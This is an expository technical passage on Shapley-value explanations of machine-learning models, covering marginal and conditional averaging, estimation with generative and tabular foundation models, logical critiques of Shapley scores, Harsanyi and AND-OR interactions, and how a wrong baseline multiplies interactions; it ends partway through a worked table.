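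*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which marginal averaging produces plainly wrong explanations. In 99% of the artificial data, all 20 variables were noisy readings of one hidden bit, so they were all near 0 or all near 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five variables followed the opposite bit. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to its first five variables, because they make it unusual. With marginal averaging, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. Conditional averaging failed far less often. Marginal averaging fails because splicing a row of zeros into a row of ones creates a new outlier, which the model then flags.

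Their census experiment is harder to interpret. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Averaged over the data, the new network's marginal attribution for sex was zero, whereas the conditional attributions were similar for the two networks. Other columns can reveal a person's sex, and the value "husband" does so directly. The marginal attribution of zero correctly reflects that the new network hardly uses the sex column, but it is no evidence that the network treats men and women alike, because the network's decisions had barely changed. A company could use the same procedure to hide discrimination.

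Taufiq, Bloebaum and Minorics, in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which evaluates the model only on inputs inside a chosen region, such as where data are reasonably common. They tested it on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, with a model that used only race on realistic inputs and only an invented, correlated column elsewhere. They report that the attributions stayed close to the marginal attributions of the unaltered model. If the region covers all inputs, the method is the same as marginal averaging. A smaller region protects better against such manipulation but moves the attributions further from the model's causal behaviour.

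Other researchers use causal relationships between the real-world variables, which neither expectation takes into account. *Asymmetric Shapley values* keeps conditional averaging but drops the symmetry axiom, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the census data, placing age, sex, race and native country first gave sex the largest attribution, although its ordinary Shapley value was fairly small. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and instead works out how setting one real-world variable would change the others. Both methods require causal knowledge that analysts often lack.

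### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither expectation is right in general. Marginal attributions are "true to the model" because they credit only the variables it uses, while conditional attributions are "true to the data" because they credit any variable that carries information about the output. Frye and colleagues have evidence for the claim about conditional attributions. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten variables from a drug-use survey and measured how much accuracy each variable added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of a single model trained on all ten.

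Chen and colleagues illustrate each purpose with an experiment. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's variables by marginal or conditional attribution and set up to ten of them to their means, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This demonstrates what marginal attributions mean, but the conditional ranking could not have done better, because setting a variable to its mean changes the log odds of such a model by exactly the marginal attribution.

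In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so the right answer was known independently of any model. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because they also credited genes the Lasso had dropped. Marginal attributions did better when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated variables. A scientist looking for causes in the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

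This distinction settles much of the dispute. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision needs marginal attributions, while a biologist choosing genes for further tests has reason to prefer conditional ones. But implausible inputs are still a problem. Marginal averaging gave bad explanations in the outlier experiment, even though the aim there was to explain the model.

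### Estimating conditional distributions

Conditional averaging is also hard in practice because few rows of data match the input exactly. If every value in $x$ is unique in the data, fixing any one variable leaves only the row $x$ itself. The first variable added then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every variable an equal share, whatever the model computes.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the effects when they fitted a Lasso to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional attributions also gave credit to the seven unused variables, while baseline Shapley gave them zero. Real correlations would produce some of that credit even with unlimited data, but exact matching distorts it further. Adding a tiny amount of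 noise to the measurements would have made all ten attributions identical. Counting rows as matches if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient's values made the method less sensitive, but the attributions changed with the width, and there was no clear way to choose it.

Statisticians therefore model the distribution. If the data are roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the absent variables are also normal once the present ones are known, and their mean is

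$$\mu_{\bar{S}} + \Sigma_{\bar{S}S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S).$$

With two variables, this means that if $x_1$ is one standard deviation above its mean, the expected value of $x_2$ is $\rho$ standard deviations above its own mean. The analyst draws the absent values from this distribution, runs the model on each completed input and averages the outputs.

Generative models do the same without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input into a short code and the other reconstructs the input from that code. A third network learns to predict the code from the present variables alone, and decoding several predicted codes gives several plausible completions of the input.

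Regression can estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ without modelling the distribution. The conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so any model trained to predict $f(x)$ from $x_S$ by minimising squared error estimates it. Frye and colleagues trained one network for all subsets and marked absent variables with −1, a value that never occurred in the data. On handwritten digits, the network's mean squared error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0257 for the autoencoder and 0.0448 for marginal averaging. This error is useful for comparing estimates of the conditional expectation, but it can't show that the conditional expectation is the better value function, because the conditional expectation minimises it by definition.

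*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) recommends a parametric method, such as the Gaussian one, when its assumptions are nearly correct. Otherwise it recommends a generative model, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Among the regression methods, training a separate regression for each subset of variables tends to be the most accurate, but $n$ variables require $2^n - 2$ regressions.

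*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids that training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of rows with known answers, plus new rows without them, and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. For each subset $S$, Olsen and Christensen gave it only the columns in $S$ and used the outputs of the model under study as the known answers.

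They first simulated eight correlated variables for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did best, as expected, because the data were normal. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. When the researchers switched to a different distribution, the methods that assumed normality did notably worse. They also tried a shortcut that needed less computation, giving TabPFN the complete table once and marking whole columns of the new rows as missing. This worked badly, probably because TabPFN's training tables contained few such cases.

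On real data, the results depended on the kind of model. For a smooth model that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight variables, TabPFN's mean squared error was 1.142, against 1.180 for the best earlier method and 9.144 for marginal averaging. TabPFN took about four minutes and the earlier method nearly 12 hours, but the times are only loosely comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method on an ordinary one. TabPFN was less accurate than tree-based regression on the two models whose outputs change in steps. Olsen and Christensen call the difference slight, which is fair for their 14-variable census model but too generous for a random forest that rated wines. On the census model, TabPFN scored 0.029, compared with 0.041 for marginal averaging, and needed three days instead of 35. On the wine model, the best version of TabPFN scored 0.129, much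 closer to marginal averaging at 0.145 than to separate random forests at 0.071.

Faster predictions make conditional Shapley values practical for more tabular datasets, but images have far too many subsets of inputs to handle one at a time. Images need a single network that handles all subsets, like the one Frye and colleagues trained.

### Huang and Marques-Silva's objection

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise an objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that applies to both expectations. They assume binary variables and treat every combination of values as equally likely. The variables are then independent, so the marginal and conditional expectations are equal, and $v(S)$ is the average output over all combinations that agree with $x$ on $S$.

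They compare Shapley values with a logical standard. A set of variables is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if no variable can be removed without losing that guarantee. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. The Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8, so $x_3$ still receives credit, because fixing it at 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4 when $x_1$ is not fixed.

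The opposite failure is more troubling. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, construct a model with two variables and any nonzero number $\alpha$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 - 6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1 + 2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, and $x_2$ then makes no difference. But $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ gets $\alpha$. The average output is $1 - \alpha$, so revealing $x_1$ first raises it by $\alpha$. Revealing $x_2$ first raises it to $1 + \alpha$, and revealing $x_1$ then lowers it by $\alpha$. The two contributions of $x_1$ cancel, as those of "bad" did in the "not bad" example. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) doesn't solve the problem, since it gives $2\alpha$ to $x_1$ and $4\alpha$ to $x_2$. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves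 that irrelevant variables can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

Critics have replied that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a score of zero for a decisive variable would mislead people whatever it measures, and that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had presented a zero as meaning no influence. The Shapley values in these examples correctly divide the difference between the output and its average among the inputs, and sufficiency is a separate question. But many users read the scores as a ranking of what decided the prediction, and the examples show that this reading can be wrong even when the calculation is exact.

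The same researchers now blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes several replacement value functions. One measures the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the variables in $S$ are fixed. In the two-variable example, this gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, as it should. It does not help in the three-variable example, where the output is already 0 or 1. The attributions only change sign, and $x_3$ still gets a nonzero attribution, −1/8.

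A stricter replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. The attributions are then 1 and 0 in the two-variable example, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the three-variable one, so irrelevant variables get an attribution of 0. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also starts from minimal sufficient sets, but combines them using indices other than the Shapley value, including two from the study of voting power.

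The stricter value function is slow to compute, because checking whether a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every input that could change the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any value function that respects relevance probably has no fast exact algorithm, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. The stricter function also ignores how close a set comes to being sufficient. A set that fixes the prediction in 99% of cases counts for no more than the empty set, even if the remaining 1% consists entirely of inputs that never occur, such as husbands who have never married.

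## Splitting a network's output into interactions

In the "not bad" example, the Shapley value of "bad" combines two effects that cancel, so it shows neither. We can instead record how much of the output belongs to each word alone and how much to the pair. Jie Ren, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University use this split to define their optimal baseline.

### The Harsanyi dividend

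An interaction is the part of the output that belongs to a set of variables jointly and not to any smaller set inside it. The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced a measure of it in 1963, now called the Harsanyi dividend. It starts with $I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$. For any other set, the dividend is whatever remains of the output after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

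$$I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} I(T).$$

| Words present | Output | Total dividends of smaller sets | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "not" and "bad" | 2 | −4 | 6 |

The two words taken separately would give −4, but the network outputs 2, so the pair has a dividend of 6.

Substituting the smaller dividends into the formula one after another leaves an expression in $v$ alone:

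$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Each term is added if it leaves out an even number of the variables in $S$ and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number. For a pair, this gives $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$, which is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6 for "not bad". A set of three variables needs eight terms, and a set of ten needs 1,024. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its set.

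Sharing every dividend equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

"Not" gets −1 + 6/2 = 2, and "bad" gets −3 + 6/2 = 0, as before. "Bad" gets zero because it lowers the score by 3 on its own and receives 3 as its half of the pair's dividend of 6. Splitting dividends equally gives the Shapley values because the dividends are the weights on the simple games in the proof of Shapley's theorem.

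*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) contains a real example of the same pattern. A version of the language model BERT trained to score film reviews gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of +0.98. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but their interaction was strongly positive. Masking "never" removed every interaction that included it, and the score fell to −0.96.

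Equal sharing can also make an influential variable look weak when other variables duplicate its role. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, use the function

$$\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8),$$

where each variable is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Adding $x_8$ to an empty input raises the output by 7, and adding $x_4$ raises it by only 4. But the Shapley value of $x_8$ is 2.5 and that of $x_4$ is 3.25, because three other variables can supply 6 of the 7 points. Chang and colleagues propose an attribution that discards negative pairwise interactions, which gives 7 to $x_8$ and 4 to $x_4$. The price is efficiency, since the attributions no longer have to add up to the change in output.

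### An identity that holds for any function

Adding up the dividends of all the sets inside $S$ gives back the output for $S$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

This is the matching theorem. The recursive definition makes it true by construction, and a short calculation proves it for the alternating sum. Substitute the alternating sum for each $I(T)$ and collect the terms that contain $v(L)$, for one set $L$ inside $S$. If $S$ has $m$ more variables than $L$, there are $\binom{m}{k}$ sets $T$ that contain $L$ and $k$ of those extra variables, so the coefficient of $v(L)$ is

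$$\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k} (-1)^k = (1-1)^m.$$

This is zero unless $m = 0$, so only $v(S)$ remains. The dividends are also the only numbers with this property, because each equation contains exactly one new unknown when we solve them in order from the empty set to larger sets.

A network with $n$ input variables has $2^n$ masked inputs, and the dividends reproduce its output on all of them. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) states this result, under the name of the Möbius transform, for any real-valued function of variables that can be on or off. The proof uses no property of neural networks. Because the result only rewrites $2^n$ outputs as $2^n$ dividends, it would hold equally for $2^n$ random numbers.

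Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, present the theorem as a guarantee of faithfulness. They draw the dividends as a causal graph, in which each set of variables is a "causal pattern" that adds its effect to the output when all its members are present. They compare how closely this graph and other explanations reproduce the network's output on masked inputs. On six networks trained on tabular data, the mean squared error of the Shapley values ranged from about 51 to 11,000, while the errors of the full set of dividends were about $10^{-9}$ or smaller. The theorem guarantees an exact match for any network, trained or untrained, so the dividends' errors are only rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

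The empirical claim is that trained networks have sparse interactions, meaning a few dividends are large and nearly all the others are close to zero. Most functions do not have this property, so finding it in trained networks could reveal something about what they learn.

### Evidence for sparsity

Ren, Li and colleagues trained networks on film reviews, grammatical judgements, handwritten digits, faces and three tables of data. Most dividends were close to zero, and the 10 to 100 largest in absolute size were usually enough to approximate the output. They also trained two networks to reproduce formulas built from known AND and OR relationships. The strongest dividends largely recovered those relationships, with overlap scores of 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1.

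Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, counted an interaction as salient if its absolute effect was more than 5% of the largest absolute effect for that input. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input for networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. For language models, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports 50 to 150 interactions per input.

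Kang and colleagues found independent evidence of sparsity, but with larger numbers of interactions. They computed every dividend for a tree-based model of breast cancer diagnosis and two BERT models, each with about 20 variables and therefore roughly one million possible dividends. They needed a few thousand dividends, well under 1% of the total, to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and most of the important ones were of low order. The functions are therefore sparse in the mathematical sense, but several thousand interactions are too many for a person to read as an explanation of one prediction.

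### AND and OR interactions

The Harsanyi dividend of a set of variables describes an AND relationship, because it contributes to the output only when all the variables in the set are present. It is a clumsy way to describe redundancy, because even a simple rule can require many nonzero dividends. If an output is 1 when at least one of two variables is present, the dividends are 1 for each variable and −1 for the pair. With ten such variables, all 1,023 nonempty sets have a dividend of 1 or −1.

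*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) therefore adds OR interactions, whose effect appears when at least one variable in the set is present. In a review that contains "boring" and "disappointing", either word might be enough to lower the score. The formula resembles the one for AND interactions, but removes variables from the full input:

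$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T), \qquad S \neq \emptyset.$$

To use both types together, the analyst splits the output on each masked input into two parts. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) writes the parts as

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

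then computes AND interactions from the first and OR interactions from the second. The two parts add up to $v(T)$ whatever the value of $\gamma_T$, so the matching theorem still holds. But there are now twice as many effects as outputs, and the solution is no longer unique. The method chooses the values of $\gamma_T$ that make the total absolute size of all the effects as small as possible.

The most extensive test so far comes from Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They studied four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. For each input they solved

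$$\min \sum_{S \subseteq N} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |h(T) - v(T)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } T \subseteq N,$$

where $h(T)$ is the sum of the effects that are active when only the variables in $T$ are present. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 2% of the average change in output between a fully masked and a complete input.

Ten variables give $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible effects. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not change much with model size. The 100 strongest effects plus a constant reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

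The objective rewards sparsity, so some of the sparsity found here would appear for any function. Minimising a sum of absolute values under 1,024 constraints of this kind always has a solution with at most 1,024 nonzero effects, so at least half of the 2,048 effects can be zero whatever the network. But the objective cannot make 100 effects fit 1,024 arbitrary outputs this closely, so the close fit shows that the networks' responses to masking are much simpler than they could have been.

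### Conditions under which sparsity follows

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that the number of salient interactions is limited under three conditions. They measured the network's output relative to its output on the fully masked input, and wrote $\bar{u}^{(m)}$ for the average of this relative output over all masked inputs with $m$ variables present.

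The first condition is that interactions above some order $M$ have no effect. The second is monotonicity, which requires $\bar{u}^{(m)}$ never to fall as $m$ grows. Individual words may still lower the output, so long as the average does not fall. The third condition prevents the average from collapsing when variables are absent:

$$\bar{u}^{(m')} \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar{u}^{(m)} \quad \text{for } m' \le m.$$

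If $p = 1$, for example, inputs with half the words present must keep at least half the average output. Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of each order grows no faster than $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$. Here $\tau$ is the threshold for salience, $\eta$ is the share of that order's effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel, and $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent.

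Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models, using ten words from each sentence as variables. They estimated $p$ at about 0.9 to 1.5. Out of 1,024 possible interactions, they found:

| Model | Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | Average number of salient interactions | Average theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
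| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

Sentences that violated monotonicity had more salient interactions, averaging about 43, 80 and 66 for the three models, but these numbers are still small, so monotonicity isn't necessary for sparsity. The first condition excluded very little in this test, because Ren, Gao and colleagues set $M$ to 9, which ruled out only the interaction of all ten words.

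Zhang and colleagues replaced the first and third conditions with smoothness. If $\bar{v}^{(k)}$ is the average output with $k$ variables present, smoothness requires

$$\left|\bar{v}^{(k+2)} - 2\bar{v}^{(k+1)} + \bar{v}^{(k)}\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. The average gain from adding one more variable must not change abruptly. Their limit on the number of salient interactions is $M/(\eta\epsilon)$, where $M$ now stands for the smallest total strength that fits the averages when each order's effects are added together before taking absolute values. The logic resembles a budget. If the total strength of all interactions is limited and each salient one uses up more than $\epsilon$, there can't be many of them. Dividing by $\eta$ allows for effects of the same order that cancel. If $M$ were 1 and $\epsilon$ were 0.02, the average $\eta$ that they measured for image networks,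 0.247, would give a limit of about 200.

Monotonicity and smoothness alone cannot prove that interactions are sparse, because they restrict only the averages, and ten variables have 11 averages but 1,024 outputs. For example, adding 5 to the interaction of one pair and subtracting 5 from that of another changes many outputs without changing any average. The argument therefore also depends on $\eta$, which is its weak point because Zhang and colleagues measured it instead of deriving it. They found $\eta$ above 0.1 for 96.6% of the language inputs and 86.9% of the images. The argument is reasonable for those inputs, but it is meant to limit the number of interactions and rests partly on a measurement of those same interactions.

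Some functions are not sparse. Ren, Gao and colleagues list outputs with random noise, large OR relationships, periodic functions, parity functions, and tasks that depend on every input. For a parity function of ten variables, where the output is 1 when an odd number of them are present and −1 otherwise, all 1,024 dividends are nonzero, and their absolute values range from 1 to 1,024.

### Whether interactions are concepts

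Ren, Li and colleagues call salient interactions "interactive concepts". In one example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and their joint effect would be the network's concept of that meaning. Li and Zhang doubted that sparsity was enough to justify the term. They said a dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation", and argued that a real concept should recur in different inputs and in different networks trained for the same task.

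They first tested whether interactions recur across inputs. For each category, they built a dictionary of the sets most often salient. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in a typical input. A recurring interaction also tended to push the output in the same direction each time it appeared, with an average agreement usually above 80%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Zhang and colleagues later found that a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in photographs of faces with glasses and 68.7% in 3D models of motorbikes.

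Li and Zhang then found that 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another, depending on the threshold for salience, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen sets. Zhang and colleagues reported that pairs of language models from different developers also shared many interactions, especially those of orders one and two.

These results are evidence of regularity, but random sets are too weak a comparison. Most of the 1,024 subsets of ten variables contain four to six variables, whereas a network's salient sets are often small. If 40 of the 55 sets of one or two variables were drawn at random for each of two networks, the networks would share about 73% of their sets without having any concept in common. The dictionary test has a similar problem. The faces and motorbikes had nine parts each, so a dictionary of 100 interactions can hold every AND and OR interaction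 of one or two parts. A fairer control would draw random sets of the same sizes as the salient ones.

Other measurements by the same group show less agreement. Ren, Li and colleagues compared the sizes of all the effects in pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of ordinary five-layer networks scored 0.37, 0.25 and 0.38 on three tabular data sets. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs, raised the scores to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.63. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image network on separate halves of a data set. The copies shared more than 70% of the effects of single variables, but about a third of the effects of order six. Overall, they shared 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones. The high-order interactions, which would represent the most elaborate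 concepts, are also the ones that grew when the network started to overfit its training data.

When both AND and OR interactions are allowed, the same network can yield different lists of interactions. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, fitted the sparsity objective twice to the same BERT model and sentence, from different starting values of $\gamma_T$. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common, although both fits had similar objective values. If interactions were concepts inside the network, the network's concepts would depend on where the analyst's optimiser started.

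Their solution is to fit several networks at once and reduce the penalty for interactions that the networks share. This produced more shared interactions for pairs of language models and for two image networks. But the lower penalty favours shared interactions, so the increase is weak evidence that separate analyses of the networks would agree.

The choice of variables also limits what an interaction can represent. In the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided an internal layer into 25 blocks, analysed the ten most active, and left the other 15 visible throughout. The number of variables has to be small in practice, because analysing all 25 blocks would require more than 33 million runs of the network per image. For text, they selected meaningful words and phrases by hand, which is partly why an interaction between two phrases is easy to read as a concept.

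*SPEX* (2025) uses a Fourier transform instead of AND interactions. Each Fourier term depends on whether an odd or even number of variables in a set are present, so the parity function, with its 1,024 nonzero dividends, has a single Fourier term. Sparsity therefore depends partly on the chosen system of description. *SPEX* also argues that AND interactions can amplify small errors. Chen, Lou and colleagues had calculated that if each output contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, an interaction of order $k$ has noise with variance $2^k\sigma^2$. At order ten, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times that of a single output. Fourier terms do not have this problem. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method of attributing interactions to reach about 1,000 variables.

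The Shanghai group concedes much of this. Zhang and colleagues write that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network does, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Ren, Gao and colleagues say it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. Ren, Li and colleagues explain that "causal patterns" refers to the mathematical relation between a network's input and output, not to causes in the world. The term is defensible in that narrow sense, because the graph correctly predicts how the output changes when someone masks a variable. But the graph does not describe the steps inside the network, and two networks with the same outputs on the masked inputs would have identical graphs.

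The graph also depends on how the variables are masked. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), marginal averaging gives a dividend of 0.4 for $x_1$ alone and −0.8 for the pair, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the dividends are 1 and −1.4, and the Shapley value is 0.3. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats fixed baselines, marginal averaging and conditional averaging as three versions of one decomposition, listed here in order of how much the data distribution influences them, from least to most.

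The number of salient interactions therefore depends on both the network and how its inputs are masked. The matching theorem holds exactly for every baseline, so Ren, Li and colleagues adjust the baseline to make the interactions sparser without losing any accuracy on the masked inputs.

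## Why a wrong baseline creates extra interactions

The number of interactions found depends on the baseline, and Ren and colleagues treat extra interactions as a sign that the baseline is wrong. In the version of their paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, they write that there was "no theory to examine" whether a baseline value faithfully represents the absence of an input variable. Their test ignores how natural the masked input looks to a person. Networks respond to different things, so a strange-looking baseline value may have no effect on one network, while an ordinary-looking one may distort another's output.

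They illustrate the idea with a bird's head. Suppose a network adds 6 points to the score for "bird" when the forehead, eyes and beak appear together (the numbers are invented). If the baseline removes the forehead completely, the network adds none of the 6 points, so the calculation assigns them all to the interaction of the three parts. Now suppose the baseline only blurs the forehead, and the network still adds 2 points when it sees a blurred forehead with sharp eyes and a sharp beak. The calculation then assigns 2 points to the eyes and beak as a pair, and only 4 to the three parts together. The network has no separate rule for eyes and beaks, and the pair gets 2 points only because the blur left some of the forehead visible.

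A baseline can also add something new. If it turns all three parts black, they may form a black line, and the network may respond to it.

### How one interaction becomes many

Ren and colleagues prove their theorems for a function that is a single product:

$$f(x) = w \prod_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \delta_j).$$

Setting any one variable to its value $\delta_j$ makes the output zero, whatever the others are. Ren and colleagues therefore regard $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ as the correct baseline. With this baseline, the output is zero unless all $n$ variables are present, so the only interaction is among all of them, and its effect is $f(x)$.

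For any other baseline, write $b_j = \delta_j + \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is the error in the baseline of variable $j$. An absent variable contributes the factor $\epsilon_j$ to the product. A present one contributes $x_j - \delta_j$, which equals $\epsilon_j + (x_j - b_j)$. The output when only the variables in $S$ are present is therefore

$$v(S) = w \prod_{j \in S} \bigl[\epsilon_j + (x_j - b_j)\bigr] \prod_{j \notin S} \epsilon_j.$$

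Multiplying out the square brackets produces one term for every set $T$ inside $S$:

$$I(T) = w \prod_{j \in T} (x_j - b_j) \prod_{j \notin T} \epsilon_j.$$

These terms add up to $v(S)$ for every $S$, and the Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers that do, so the terms are the dividends.

The last product contains the errors of all the variables outside $T$. If even one of those variables has a correct baseline, its error is zero and the whole term vanishes. Every surviving interaction must therefore include all the variables with correct baselines. Each of the $m'$ variables with wrong baselines can be either in or out, which allows up to $2^{m'}$ interactions. An interaction of order $k$ consists of the $n - m'$ correctly masked variables and $k - n + m'$ of the others, so there are $\binom{m'}{k-n+m'}$ of them. For a product of five variables, the counts are:

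| Wrong baseline values | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 32 |

The interaction of order 0 is the constant $v(\emptyset)$. All the surplus interactions have a lower order than the original. The totals are upper limits because a variable that equals its wrong baseline removes every interaction that includes it.

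One of the paper's test functions is the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ at the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The correct baseline of 0 for every variable produces one interaction, with an effect of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 for every variable, each factor in the formula for $I(T)$ is 0.5, so there are 32 interactions, each with an effect of 1/32. If we leave out the constant, the interaction of all five variables accounts for only 1/31 of the total strength. An analyst reading that list would have no reason to suspect that the function is a single product.

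The Shapley values, however, barely change. Each variable gets 0.2 with the correct baseline and about 0.194 with the wrong one, because the variables are interchangeable in both cases and the output at the wrong baseline is only 1/32. The number of extra interactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a wrong baseline distorts the attributions.

The theorems also describe only the first kind of failure, in which a mask leaves part of an old interaction behind. They do not cover the black line, because a product has no training data and so no out-of-distribution inputs. Ren and colleagues say that most new interactions are remnants of old ones, but the theorems cannot show this for a real network.

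### Two baselines for the same product

Their main example is $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input (3, 4), where the output is $w$. They compare the correct baseline, (2, 3), with (1, 1).

| Variables present | Output, baseline (2, 3) | Dividend | Output, baseline (1, 1) | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | $2w$ | $2w$ |
| $x_p$ | 0 | 0 | $-2w$ | $-4w$ |
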